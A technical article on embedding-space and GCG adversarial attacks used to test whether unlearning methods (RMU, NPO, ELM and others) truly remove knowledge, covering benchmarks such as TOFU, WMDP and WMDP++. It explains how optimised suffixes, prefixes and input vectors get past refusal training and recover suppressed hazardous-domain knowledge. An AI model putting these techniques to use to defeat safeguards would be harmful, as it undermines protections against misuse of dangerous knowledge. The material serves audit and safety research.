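# Embedding-space attacks on language models and the recovery of unlearned knowledge

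## Background: model inputs, unlearning and the question of hidden knowledge

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove chosen information from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. In a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, that information might be one person's private details, a copyrighted novel, or knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. Developers can usually stop a model from giving the information when a user asks for it directly, but it is much harder to establish whether the model still contains it. One test, the embedding-space attack, keeps the model fixed, appends a few adjustable lists of numbers to a question, and tunes them until the model begins an answer. What this test can prove depends on how a model takes in text, what unlearning changes inside it, and how a stored fact can fail to appear in an answer.

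### Tokens, embeddings and loss

A language model computes with numbers, so text must first be converted into them. A program called a tokeniser splits the text into tokens, which are whole words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. *Who's Harry Potter?* (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023) includes a passage in which the tokeniser of Meta's Llama 2 splits "Ravenclaw" into four tokens (R, aven, c and law). The tokenisation of "Harry" depends on whether a space comes before it.

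The model then replaces each token with its embedding, a vector (list of numbers) that it learned in training and stores in a table with one row per token. Each layer transforms these vectors arithmetically, and researchers call the intermediate results activations or hidden states. The vocabulary is finite but the embedding space is continuous, so almost every point in it matches no token. The network can still process any such point, because its arithmetic does not require an input vector to match a token.

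At the end, the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. After the words "Harry Potter studies", the Llama 2 chat model gives "magic" a probability of 0.22, "at" 0.17 and "the" 0.09. To write a longer text, a program picks a token, appends it to the input and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is therefore the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed given the tokens before it.

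Cross-entropy loss measures how badly the model predicts a given text. For a question $q$ and an answer $a$ of $|a|$ tokens it is

$$\ell = -\frac{1}{|a|}\sum_{i=1}^{|a|}\log p(a_i \mid q, a_{<i}),$$

where $a_{<i}$ stands for the answer tokens before the $i$-th. A token with probability 1 adds nothing to the sum. One with probability 0.22 adds about 1.5 (in natural logarithms), and one with probability 0.016 about 4.1.

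The gradient of the loss gives the rate at which the loss changes as each adjustable number changes. In ordinary training, those numbers are the weights, the billions of values that determine what the network computes, and gradient descent moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Embedding-space attacks use the same calculation but freeze the weights and adjust the input vectors instead.

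### What unlearning is supposed to achieve

Interest in unlearning grew out of data protection law. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people demand that their personal data be erased. Researchers often read it as covering models trained on the data, though Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) note in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that this reading is still disputed. The obvious remedy is to delete the data and retrain the model, but this takes a great deal of computation. Eldan and Russinovich report that the original training of the smallest Llama 2 model took more than 184,000 GPU-hours, compared with about one for their unlearning procedure.

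Retraining nevertheless supplies the definition. Call the training data $D$ and the part to be forgotten, the forget set, $F$. What remains, $D \setminus F$, is the retain set. Training involves random choices, so a dataset determines a probability distribution over models and not a single model. Unlearning is exact if the models it produces have the same distribution as models trained from scratch on $D \setminus F$. Approximate unlearning allows a bounded distance between the distributions. In a version that Yoon, Jun and No (2026) set out in *Position*, every set $S$ of possible models has to satisfy

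$$\Pr[\text{unlearned} \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\text{retrained} \in S] + \delta,$$

and the same inequality with the two models exchanged. When $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both zero, the unlearning is exact. Yoon and colleagues would reserve the word "unlearning" for methods that aim at this standard. Common usage is much looser, and it covers methods that only try to stop a model from saying certain things.

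Unlearning methods for large language models offer no such guarantee in practice. The best available check is often a comparison with a reference model, a similar model trained without the forget set, which shows how a model behaves when the knowledge is absent.

### Methods

Gradient ascent, the simplest method, changes the weights to raise the loss on the forget set. Its updates do not weaken once a text has become improbable. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) show in *Negative Preference Optimization* that the model soon produces gibberish, a failure they call catastrophic collapse. To counter this, gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set, minimising the retain loss minus the forget loss.

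Negative preference optimisation, or NPO, is Zhang and colleagues' own remedy. It compares the probability $p_\theta$ that the changing model gives a forget-set answer with the probability $p_0$ from the original model, and minimises the average of

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+\left(\frac{p_\theta}{p_0}\right)^{\beta}\right).$$

As the ratio approaches zero, so does the gradient, and the method stops lowering the probability of answers it has already made improbable. The constant $\beta$ controls how soon this happens, and as $\beta$ approaches zero, NPO reduces to gradient ascent.

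Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), as described in Ren, Xing and colleagues' survey *SoK* (2025), fine-tunes a few layers so that forget-set text produces activations close to a fixed random vector. A second term in the loss keeps the activations for retain-set text near their original values. As a result, later layers receive noise when the input concerns the subject to be forgotten.

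Eldan and Russinovich avoided gradient ascent because it can damage general language ability. If a novel contains the words "Hello. My name is Harry", training the model not to predict "Harry" mostly makes it worse at predicting how people introduce themselves. So for every token in the Harry Potter books, they estimated what a model that had never trained on the books would predict instead. They trained a copy of the model further on the books, then lowered the original model's scores for the tokens that the copy scored higher. They also replaced about 1,500 expressions specific to the books with generic ones ("Hogwarts" with "Mystic Academy", "Quidditch" with "Skyball") and recorded how the original model continued the altered text. To produce the unlearned model, they fine-tuned the original model on the unaltered passages, with these generic predictions as the correct answers.

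### Benchmarks

That model, usually known by the paper's title, has become a test case. On 300 prompts about the books, its score for familiarity with the series fell from 0.290 to 0.007, while its results on general benchmarks dropped by at most a few points. When asked who Harry Potter is, it describes a British actor, writer and director. Nobody has trained Llama 2 without Harry Potter, so there is no reference model to compare it with. The books are so widely discussed that it would be hard to decide which texts to leave out.

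Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) built *TOFU*, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, to avoid this difficulty. They had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. One question is what genre Carmen Montenegro mostly writes in, and the answer is historical fiction. A model first learns about all 200 authors through fine-tuning and then has to unlearn 2, 10 or 20 of them. Since the authors do not exist, the experimenter knows exactly where the model's information came from, and can make a reference model with little compute by fine-tuning on only the other authors. *TOFU* has become the default test bed for unlearning in language models, according to *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025).

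TOFU's main measure, forget quality, is based on a truth ratio for each question. This ratio is the average probability of several false answers divided by the probability of a paraphrased true answer, with an adjustment for length. A statistical test then checks whether the unlearned model's ratios could have come from the same distribution as the reference model's, and a high p-value counts as good forgetting. Maini and colleagues tried four methods, and none reached a p-value of 0.05 even on the smallest forget set, which had forty questions about two authors. The test could therefore still distinguish the unlearned models from models that had never been trained on those authors.

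*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the third benchmark, Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which tests dangerous knowledge with multiple-choice questions in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. It leaves out the most sensitive material. Each question has four options, and the model's answer is whichever of A, B, C and D has the highest logit, so guessing scores 25%. On the biology part, which has 1,273 questions according to *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025), that is about 318 correct answers. Unlearning aims to bring the score down to 25% and no lower, since a model that did reliably worse than chance would have to be using some information about the right answers to avoid them. As Yoon and colleagues point out, WMDP has no precisely defined forget set and no retrained model. A score of 25% shows that the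 model does no better than chance on the questions, but it doesn't show why.

### Removal and suppression

An unlearned model can fail a question because the fact is gone from its weights, or because the fact is still there but something keeps it from reaching the output. Bogen and colleagues call the corresponding goals removal and suppression. Deeb and Roger (2024) define removal precisely in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Had it been founded in 1949, the model would have trained on that year and then unlearned it instead. If unlearning removes the fact, the final weights should not differ predictably between the two cases, which means the mutual information between the unlearned weights and the answer is zero.

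A wrong answer does not show that a model has forgotten something. Suppose that before unlearning a model gives "Ron" a probability of 0.9 as the name of Harry Potter's best friend, and afterwards gives "Sarah" 0.4 and "Ron" 0.3. A program that always picks the most likely token will print "Sarah", and the model will seem to have forgotten, although 0.3 is far higher than the probability a model not trained on the books would give "Ron". Maini and colleagues call this an "illusion of forgetting", and it is one reason they compare probabilities as well as printed answers.

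Checking probabilities is still not enough, because the fact may turn up under a different input. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) reports that the Harry Potter model readily gives facts about the series when the question is in Russian. *Soft Prompt Threats* (2024) reports that optimised input vectors changed the model's answer about Harry's two best friends from "Sarah and Tom" to Ron Weasley and Hermione Granger. Eldan and Russinovich had warned that their prompts might miss what more adversarial methods could extract.

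A model that doesn't answer a question may still contain the answer. Before any training on *TOFU*, Llama 2 scores 0.36 on ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, presumably because the answers repeat much of the questions' wording. A model that refuses every question scores close to zero, lower than a model that never had the information, because it has learned to behave differently and not because it has forgotten more.

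Some evidence of suppression comes from the model's activations. Ren and colleagues describe experiments in which gradient ascent on *TOFU* moved the activations for forget-set questions into a separate cluster, far from the activations for authors the model had never met. Adding a forget-set question to an ordinary one also made the model answer the ordinary one badly. In the unlearned model, forget-set questions evidently triggered failure. These results do not quite establish that the answers were still stored, since the unlearning run itself trains on those questions and could have taught the model to recognise them, but they do show that the model differed from one that had never trained on those authors.

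Deeb and Roger's own experiment tests storage more directly. They unlearned a collection of mutually independent facts, fine-tuned the model again on four fifths of them, and tested it on the remaining fifth. Knowing the year of one event does not help in guessing the year of another, so if the model recovered the held-out answers, it must have retained them. For facts from the original training, the unlearned model's accuracy reached at least 88% of what the original model scored after the same fine-tuning, whether the unlearning method was gradient difference, RMU, or training on random wrong answers. The percentage compares raw multiple-choice scores, which include lucky guesses, so it is not the share of facts that survived, but scores close to the original level are well above what guessing could explain. Deeb and Roger also found signs that facts learned in a later round of fine-tuning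 are easier to remove, which is a reason for caution about *TOFU*, where the model learns all the facts that way.

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) goes further and conjectures that existing unlearning methods in general suppress the output but leave the knowledge in the hidden states. These experiments don't support a claim that strong, but they do make suppression the natural first hypothesis when an unlearned model gives a wrong answer.

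A correct answer also doesn't prove that a model has retained a fact. Bogen and colleagues observe that a model may produce a phone number that was never in its training data, using what it has learned about phone numbers, and that a user's prompt may supply enough details for the model to infer the rest. The concern is more serious for inputs tuned by gradient descent, because the tuning itself could write the answer into the input. So when an unlearned model produces a forgotten fact in response to an optimised vector, researchers have to check whether the fact came from the weights or from the vector.

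### Who can run these tests

Computing a gradient with respect to an input vector requires the model's weights, because the calculation works backwards through the whole network. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "white-box access" for cases where the tester can inspect weights, activations and gradients. With black-box access, the tester can only send queries and observe the outputs, and most audits of leading systems up to that time had worked this way. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) stresses that the results of black-box tests faithfully reflect how the system would behave in practice. However, these tests can completely miss residual knowledge that no ordinary question brings out.

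Developers have white-box access to their own models and can grant it to auditors. Anyone can get the same access to an open-weight model by downloading its weights. Eldan and Russinovich published their unlearned model for this reason and invited others to look for what was left. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a survey by Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), lists tuning input vectors among the options of a "gray-box" attacker, who knows the model's family and how its developers unlearned it. If the family is open, that knowledge is practically as good as the weights, because the attacker can download them. This isn't so for a model behind a commercial interface, where suppression can be a workable defence as long as the weights stay private. Once they are public, anyone with the hardware to run the model and compute its gradients has access to whatever the unlearning left behind.

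## Searching for adversarial words: GCG and its use on unlearned models

Anyone who has a model's weights can use its gradients to choose an input, instead of guessing which question might bring out residual knowledge. When the input must consist of real tokens, the standard method is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) developed it in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* to find adversarial suffixes. An adversarial suffix is a string of tokens that, when appended to a harmful request, makes a chat model comply even though it was trained to refuse. The suffix usually reads as gibberish, because the search can use any token and does not optimize for readability. Researchers soon tried the same search on unlearned models. If unlearning only keeps a fact from reaching the output, a method that overcomes refusals might overcome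 that too.

### An opening as the target

The search needs a quantity to minimise. For a question $q$, a suffix $s$ and a target text $z$ of $m$ tokens, GCG lowers

$$\mathcal{L}(s) = -\sum_{j=1}^{m}\log p(z_j \mid q, s, z_{<j}),$$

which is the cross-entropy loss of the target. It is small when the model is likely to begin its reply with $z$.

The target is an affirmative start that stops before the names, such as "Sure, Harry Potter's two best friends are". A pair of names is a more natural continuation of those words than a refusal, so the suffix only has to make the model produce the opening. Targeting the whole reply would make the search harder, because a correct reply can be worded in many ways and much of the search would go into matching one particular wording.

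In an audit of unlearning, putting the full answer in the target would also spoil the test, because the tuning could build the names into the suffix. If the target stops before the names, the loss doesn't favour the right names over wrong ones. If the model then gives the right names, they more likely came from its weights than from the suffix. But the model can also write the target opening and continue with wrong names, such as "Sarah and Tom", so the tester has to score the text that comes after the target.

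### One round of the search

GCG starts from an arbitrary suffix and changes it one token at a time. Testing every possible change would take far too long. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so a suffix of twenty tokens has about 640,000 possible single-token changes, and each would need its own run of the model.

The gradient narrows the choice. One can write the token at position $i$ as a one-hot vector, a list as long as the vocabulary with a 1 in that token's place and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying this list by the embedding table picks out the token's embedding $x_i$. This makes it possible to differentiate the loss with respect to every entry of the list, including the entries for tokens that are not there. For a token $v$ with embedding $E_v$, the derivative is

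$$g_{i,v} = E_v \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_i}.$$

Replacing the current token $u$ with $v$ changes the loss by roughly $g_{i,v} - g_{i,u}$. The most negative values of $g_{i,v}$ therefore mark the most promising replacements, and a single backward pass through the network yields the values for all tokens at all positions. One round of the search, as *Advancing Adversarial Suffix Transfer Learning on Aligned Large Language Models* (2024) sets it out, then goes as follows:

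1. Compute the gradient at every position of the suffix.
2. At each position, shortlist the tokens with the most negative values.
3. Make a batch of candidate suffixes, each of which differs from the current one by a single random swap from the shortlists.
4. Run the model on each candidate, compute its true loss, and keep the candidate with the lowest.

The winner becomes the starting point for the next round. To find a universal suffix, meant to work on many questions, the tester adds up the gradients and losses over several questions and otherwise follows the same steps. Zou and colleagues leave the user's own words unchanged because they want a suffix that works with any instruction. They also found that their suffixes worked to a notable degree on models whose weights the search had not used.

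### A two-dimensional example

Suppose embeddings have two dimensions, the suffix is a single token, and the loss at $(x, y)$ is $(x-1)^2 + (y-1)^2$. The current token lies at $(0,0)$, where the loss is 2 and the gradient is $(-2,-2)$. The vocabulary contains four other tokens. The dot product of each token's displacement from $(0,0)$ with the gradient gives the predicted change in loss.

| Token | Embedding | Predicted change | Predicted loss | True loss |
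|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | −4 | −2 | 2 |
| B | (0, −1) | +2 | 4 | 5 |
| C | (3, 3) | −12 | −10 | 8 |
| D | (1, 0) | −2 | 0 | 1 |

The gradient ranks C first by a wide margin, although moving there would quadruple the loss. C lies in the right direction but much too far away. The prediction extends the slope at $(0,0)$ in a straight line and reaches a loss of −10, which is impossible because a sum of squares cannot be negative. GCG cannot take a short step towards C because tokens sit at fixed points, often far apart.

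GCG therefore uses the gradient only to shortlist tokens, then chooses among them by their true loss. Testing a shortlist of C, A and D finds D, which has a loss of 1, but if the shortlist held only C and A, the best swap would leave the loss at 2. In practice, GCG tests only a random sample of the shortlisted swaps, so it can also miss a good token by chance. Once the search reaches D, it cannot improve further, because every other token has a higher loss. The point $(1,1)$ has a loss of zero, but no token lies there, so only a search that adjusts the vector itself can reach it.

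### Why the plain search fails against RMU

Li and colleagues tried GCG on a model unlearned with RMU, their own method, and reported that the model resisted the attack. In *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024) propose an explanation based on the first step of the search.

Let $\mathbf{u}$ be RMU's fixed random vector and $c$ the number that sets its size. Dang, Pham and colleagues assume that the unlearning succeeds almost perfectly, so that in an early layer the activation at every token of a forget-set text is $c\mathbf{u} + \boldsymbol{\epsilon}$, where $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ is a small random error. The later layers then receive practically the same input whatever the suffix contains. By the chain rule, one factor of GCG's gradient is the rate at which the early layer's activations change with the suffix.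 That factor is now close to zero, so the gradient becomes uninformative and a shortlist drawn from it is little better than a random selection. In the two-dimensional example, the surface would be flat around $(0,0)$. Token D would still have a loss of 1, but the gradient would no longer point towards it.

The argument is plausible, but it has gaps. It assumes that a forget-set question followed by an arbitrary string still produces activations near $c\mathbf{u}$, though RMU training never included such strings. A small gradient is also not enough to defeat GCG, which uses only the ranking of the tokens and would produce the same shortlist if every value shrank a thousandfold. For GCG to fail, the small differences that remain must also be unrelated to the target. Dang, Pham and colleagues set out to explain the failed attack by Li and colleagues, and they cite that same failure as confirmation.

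The argument still shows why a failed attack is not evidence that the knowledge was removed. It concerns only the path from the input to the early layer, so GCG would fail in the same way even if the later layers still held every unlearned fact.

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, found that an affirmative start also fails against RMU. They gave an RMU model a question and the beginning of a correct reply, as if the model had already written it. The model did not recover from the noise at any of the lengths they tried. Even a suffix that achieved GCG's objective perfectly would guarantee only such a beginning, so better gradients alone would not have made the attack work.

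The noise accumulates as the model writes. When Łucki and colleagues asked a harmless question about how to protect oneself from bacteria, the model began with sensible advice about washing hands, then misspelled "sanitizer", and ended in disconnected fragments. They suggest a feedback loop in which each mention of a sensitive subject adds noise and the reply keeps mentioning such subjects. They also warn that standard GCG can make noise-based unlearning look more successful than it is.

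### Enhanced GCG

Łucki and colleagues therefore changed both the position of the adversarial tokens and the objective. The activations at each token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so a suffix cannot affect how the model processes the question, and the noise is already present when the suffix begins. Enhanced GCG instead places the optimised tokens as a prefix to the question, where they can prevent the noise.

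The new objective, which builds on an attack by Thompson and Sklar, makes use of the original model from before unlearning. The original model writes a continuation of the question, and the opening of that continuation serves as the target text. For the tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$ that come next, the search also minimises the distance between the two models' internal states,

$$\frac{1}{n\,|L|}\sum_{l \in L}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left\lVert h^{\text{unlearned}}_l(t_i) - h^{\text{original}}_l(t_i)\right\rVert_2^2,$$

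where $h_l(t_i)$ is the activation at token $t_i$ in layer $l$, and $L$ is a chosen set of layers. Both models receive the prefix. Against RMU, the comparison also covers the question's own tokens and gives more weight to the early ones. Plain GCG asks for a certain opening, whereas this objective asks for a prefix under which the unlearned model computes what the original would have computed.

Łucki and colleagues used Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, and the biology part of WMDP. They optimised a prefix on six questions that the original model answered correctly and the unlearned model did not, then put it in front of every question in the set. Accuracy rose from 29.9% to 53.9% for the RMU model and from 29.5% to 46.0% for a model unlearned with NPO. The original model scores 64.4%, so the prefixes restored about 70% of the accuracy lost to RMU and 47% of that lost to NPO. On the cybersecurity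 questions, where the original model scores only 42.6%, the RMU model's accuracy rose from 27.7% to 35.3%.

Łucki and colleagues also trained a third model, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of safety training, to make Zephyr refuse the biology questions. Refusal training isn't generally expected to remove knowledge, yet enhanced GCG raised this model's accuracy only from 27.9% to 49.0%, recovering 58% of what it had lost. The attack therefore misses a good deal of knowledge even when most of it is presumably still present, so the 47% recovery for NPO is weak evidence that NPO removed anything.

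### Where the recovered answers came from

Anyone who has the original model can ask it the questions directly, so the attack is of little use for stealing knowledge. It is useful for diagnosing whether unlearning worked, but its reliance on the original model complicates the diagnosis. The search uses that model's text and internal states, so some of the forgotten information could pass from the original model into the prefix.

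This is a serious problem for the six training questions. The original model answers them correctly, so its continuations presumably contain the correct options, and the target then includes the answers. Success on those six questions therefore gives no information about the unlearned model's weights. But they are less than half a percent of the 1,273 questions in the set. The RMU model gained 24 percentage points, or about 305 more correct answers, almost all on questions the search had never used.

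The optimisation had no way to put the answers to the other questions into the prefix, because it used neither those questions nor the original model's activations on them. The prefix was long enough to hold the answers, since a hundred tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can encode about 1,500 bits, it has at least that many tokens, and the answers to 300 questions with four options need only 600 bits. Some questions may overlap in subject with the six, but hardly 300 of them. A prefix could easily induce a general preference for one letter, but that would score only around 25% if the correct letters are evenly spread. Luck in choosing among prefixes doesn't explain the gain either. Łucki and colleagues analysed 24 prefixes of varying quality for the RMU model, but the standard error on 1,273 questions is only about 1.4 points.

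Another experiment in the same paper supports this reading. Łucki and colleagues inserted stray characters to break up the words that set off RMU's noise, choosing the places from the model's activations without reference to any answer. At the best setting, the RMU model scored within 2.2 points of the original model on the same altered questions. The stray characters seem unlikely to have supplied the answers.

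The recovered accuracy therefore came mostly from the weights, but it is less certain what knowledge produced it. RMU's noise affects harmless biology too, as the question about bacteria shows, so a prefix that suppresses the noise restores the model's general biology knowledge along with anything more specific. General knowledge is often enough to rule out one or two of four options. Without a reference model, nobody can say how well a model that knew ordinary biology but no dangerous details would score. The result shows that the RMU model still stored much more knowledge than its score of 29.9% suggested, but not that any particular dangerous fact survived.

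Łucki and colleagues also found that fluency is a poor indicator of recovered knowledge. They easily found prefixes that made the RMU model converse fluently again, but its answers were often wrong and overconfident. The prefixes with the highest accuracy did not necessarily produce the most natural text, so an audit that counted affirmative, coherent replies as successes would have ranked the prefixes wrongly.

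### WMDP++

*Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2026) introduces WMDP++, an extension of the WMDP benchmark published in August 2026. WMDP++ reports the highest accuracy achieved by any of three attacks: enhanced GCG, Dialogue Injection and Crescendo. The last two place the question at the end of a scripted conversation and need no access to the weights. WMDP++ also adds 100 "boundary" questions each for biology and cybersecurity, which are harmless but close to the forgotten subject and meant for experts.

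The benchmark compares RMU and NPO with three newer methods. ELM (Erasure of Language Memory) trains the model to avoid tokens that would indicate expertise in the subject. SimNPO is a version of NPO that does not need the original model's probabilities. OrthoGrad removes the part of each forgetting update that would interfere with the retain set. The table gives Diamant and colleagues' biology accuracies in per cent.

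| Model and method | No attack | Enhanced GCG | Highest of three attacks | Boundary questions, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 69.1 | – | – | 100 |
| RMU | 25.0 | 28.1 | 28.1 | 26 |
| ELM | 33.2 | 49.1 | 49.1 | 48 |
| NPO | 29.5 | 54.2 | 54.2 | 36 |
| SimNPO | 26.1 | 60.1 | 60.1 | 29 |
| OrthoGrad | 27.4 | 62.5 | 62.5 | 38 |
| Zephyr-7B, original | 65.9 | – | – | 98 |
| RMU | 31.7 | 36.4 | 36.4 | 47 |
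| ELM | 26.6 | 49.3 | 54.1 | 28 |
| NPO | 25.3 | 51.7 | 51.7 | 26 |
| SimNPO | 45.6 | 41.4 | 41.4 | 67 |
| OrthoGrad | 30.7 | 47.4 | 47.4 | 36 |

GCG produced the highest attack score on nine of the ten unlearned models. The exception is ELM on Zephyr, where Crescendo scored higher with an ordinary conversation than GCG did with its gradient search. The maximum leaves out the score without an attack, so it can understate the worst case. SimNPO on Zephyr, for example, scores 45.6% with no attack and 41.4% under the best attack.

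Without an attack, RMU on Llama-3-8B scores about the same as SimNPO and OrthoGrad, but enhanced GCG raises both of those above 60% and changes RMU's score by only three points. Diamant and colleagues take this as a sign of robust erasure, but the last column makes it hard to accept that the forgetting was selective. On the harmless boundary questions, the same model falls from 100% to 26%, which is the level of guessing, and on ordinary school and college biology it falls from 74.7% to 37.9%. The boundary questions are imperfect, since GPT-5.2 wrote them, a human expert checked only the cybersecurity half, and the original Llama's perfect score suggests that they are easier than intended. But a drop of 74 points is far too large to blame on the sample.

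A model that can no longer answer general biology questions will also resist attempts to extract the dangerous part. Its resistance could mean that RMU destroyed the knowledge along with much else, or that it masked the whole subject with noise. Dang, Pham and colleagues had already found, mainly on Zephyr, that a larger $c$ pulls forget-set activations closer to the random vector and does more damage to general knowledge. Diamant and colleagues set $c$ to 30 for this model, compared with 6.5 in the earlier work. The two values are not strictly comparable because the typical size of activations differs between models, but strong noise would explain both the uninformative gradients and the model's failure on biology questions, even if RMU erased nothing.

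Suppression can also cause low scores on harmless questions. Zephyr unlearned with ELM answered 28% of the boundary questions when they were asked alone, but 93% when Diamant and colleagues put solved boundary questions before them. Most of the harmless knowledge the model seemed to have lost was still there. The other unlearning methods showed no such recovery.

A GCG score is a lower bound on what some input could extract, and the Zephyr results also show how much that bound depends on the search. Diamant and colleagues attacked the same public RMU model as Łucki and colleagues and used their published code, but their prefix reached 36.4%, compared with 53.9% for the earlier one (51.4% with the questions in chat format). Since the model was the same, the difference of at least 15 points has to come from the search or from how the two groups presented the questions. One possible cause is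 that the later experiment included a term favouring fluent text, which Łucki and colleagues had dropped. Random starting points and the choice of training questions may also have contributed.

### Comparison with attacks that alter the model

*Beyond forgetting* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) provides a clearer case of enhanced GCG failing to recover knowledge that the model still had. It examines relatives of RMU that shift forget-set activations along a chosen direction, which can be random or correspond to a concept such as truthfulness, positive sentiment or refusal. The researchers made four such versions of Zephyr and attacked each in several ways. The original model scored 63.9% on WMDP's biology questions.

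Enhanced GCG had little effect on three of the four unlearned models. Accuracy rose from 26.8% to 30.1% for the random direction and from 29.7% to 33.1% for truthfulness, and did not rise for sentiment. It rose more for the refusal version, from 26.2% to 41.4%. Orthogonalisation raised accuracy on all four to between 62.5% and 63.8%. This attack measures the average difference between the original and unlearned models' activations at each layer, and removes that direction from the unlearned model. Pruning, which deletes the weights that matter most for the forgetting, reached between 47.6% and 57.2%. Fine-tuning on five forget-set texts was less consistent, and for the truthfulness version it recovered less than the GCG prefix did.

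Orthogonalisation also relies on the original model, but it removes the same direction for every question, and one direction per layer cannot hold the answers to hundreds of questions. Nearly all the lost accuracy was therefore recoverable from the weights, in models where enhanced GCG had recovered almost none of it. An auditor who ran only the prefix attack on the sentiment version would have missed this.

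*Beyond forgetting* again attributes the weakness of GCG to uninformative gradients. The 2024 derivation does not apply directly to the newer models because it requires the early layer to produce a constant, $c\mathbf{u}$, for all forget-set text. The training target for these models is the original activation plus a fixed vector, and the original activation still varies with the input. A large added vector may make that variation negligible in later layers, but this is a different mechanism from the one in the derivation.

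The same caution applies when developers cite resistance to enhanced GCG in support of a new method. In *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) train models so that the activations for toxic text become indistinguishable from those for harmless text, and report that the trained models withstand enhanced GCG. They also tested the models against orthogonalisation and further fine-tuning, which provide stronger evidence for their claim of erasure because neither depends on a search over tokens.

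## Optimising vectors instead of words

GCG could not reach the point $(1,1)$ in the two-dimensional example. An auditor who runs the model on their own hardware can avoid this limit by bypassing the tokeniser and the embedding table and passing vectors straight to the network. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues do this in *Soft Prompt Threats*, where they present the embedding-space attack as a way both to get around refusal training and to probe unlearned models.

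### The update

Let $e$ be the embeddings of the question's tokens and $v$ the appended vectors, each of which has as many numbers as a token's embedding. One step of the attack is

$$v^{(t+1)} = v^{(t)} - \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\!\left(\nabla_{v}\,\mathcal{L}\big(F(e \,\|\, v^{(t)}),\, y\big)\right).$$

Here $t$ counts the steps, $\|$ joins the two lists of vectors end to end, and $F$ is the model, whose weights stay frozen. The target text is $y$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the cross-entropy loss between the model's predictions and that text. The gradient $\nabla_v$ has one entry for every number in $v$. The sign function replaces each entry with +1, −1 or 0, so each step moves every number with a non-zero gradient up or down by exactly the step size $\alpha$, in all the vectors at once.

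Schwinn and colleagues also tried ordinary gradient descent, a version with momentum and one that rescales the gradient, and found signed steps the most stable. Signed steps ignore the gradient's size, so a very small gradient does not slow the search. A gradient whose direction is mostly noise would still send the search in the wrong direction, so the explanation offered for GCG's failure against RMU could also apply when optimising vectors.

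Attacks on image classifiers usually keep the altered picture close to the original. Schwinn and colleagues set no such limit on the vectors, because they want to know the model's worst-case behaviour. The only bound comes from the procedure, which can move each number by at most $t\alpha$ in $t$ steps. They leave the question's own embeddings unchanged because, according to the first preprint of *Soft Prompt Threats*, altering them risks overfitting and could make the model's text worse. Keeping them unchanged also helps in an audit, because the model still receives the original question.

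To test the vectors, the program gives the model the question, the vectors and the target text as the opening of the answer, and lets it continue from there. The continuation therefore depends on the supplied opening as well as on the vectors. Separating the two effects requires a second run with the same opening but without the optimised vectors.

An input that matches no token could have made a network write nonsense. Schwinn and colleagues measured the perplexity of the output, which is low when a text is easy for a language model to predict, and found that it fell under attack for every model they examined. Low perplexity is only weak evidence of quality, because repetitive text is also easy to predict. The researchers also noticed that when the optimisation started from one repeated character, the model often repeated that character in its answer.

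### Individual and universal vectors

An individual attack optimises a separate set of vectors for each question. For question $i$, with embeddings $e_i$ and target $y_i$, it solves

$$\min_{v_i}\ \mathcal{L}\big(F(e_i \,\|\, v_i),\, y_i\big).$$

A universal attack looks for one set of vectors that works for all $N$ questions, by minimising the average loss:

$$\min_{v}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}\big(F(e_i \,\|\, v),\, y_i\big).$$

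A vector optimised for one question can adapt to that question's wording. A universal vector is optimised across many questions, so it has to rely on something they share, and an auditor can test it on questions left out of the optimisation.

Schwinn and colleagues tested refusal training by optimising universal vectors on half of a set of harmful requests and trying them on the other half. The vectors succeeded on 91.6% of the new requests for Llama 2 and on more than 96% for two models with a defence called circuit breaking. This suggests that the refusals share a mechanism that a single vector can switch off. Forgotten facts differ from one another, so a vector that helps with unseen questions about them must bring out something more specific than willingness to answer.

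### Decoding intermediate layers

An unlearned model might compute a forgotten name halfway through the network and then suppress it in the later layers. To look for such cases, *Soft Prompt Threats* adds a variant, the multi-layer attack, based on the logit lens. A model normally converts only the last layer's hidden state into scores for the vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same conversion to earlier layers to see which token scores highest at each one.

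At each step of the answer, the program records the highest-scoring token from each chosen layer. It then appends only the last layer's token to the input and runs the model again. A model with 32 layers produces 32 parallel texts, one of which is its ordinary answer.

In the tests on the Harry Potter model, the last layer gave the most correct answers, and the first 16 layers gave none. The procedure itself makes multi-token names hard to find in the other layers. If an intermediate layer predicts the first of the four tokens in "Ravenclaw" but the last layer outputs a different token, the next step continues from the last layer's token, and the intermediate layer has little chance to complete the name. However, 32 texts offer more chances of a lucky match than one, so a fair comparison between models has to use the same layers and the same number of attempts.

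### The two-dimensional example again

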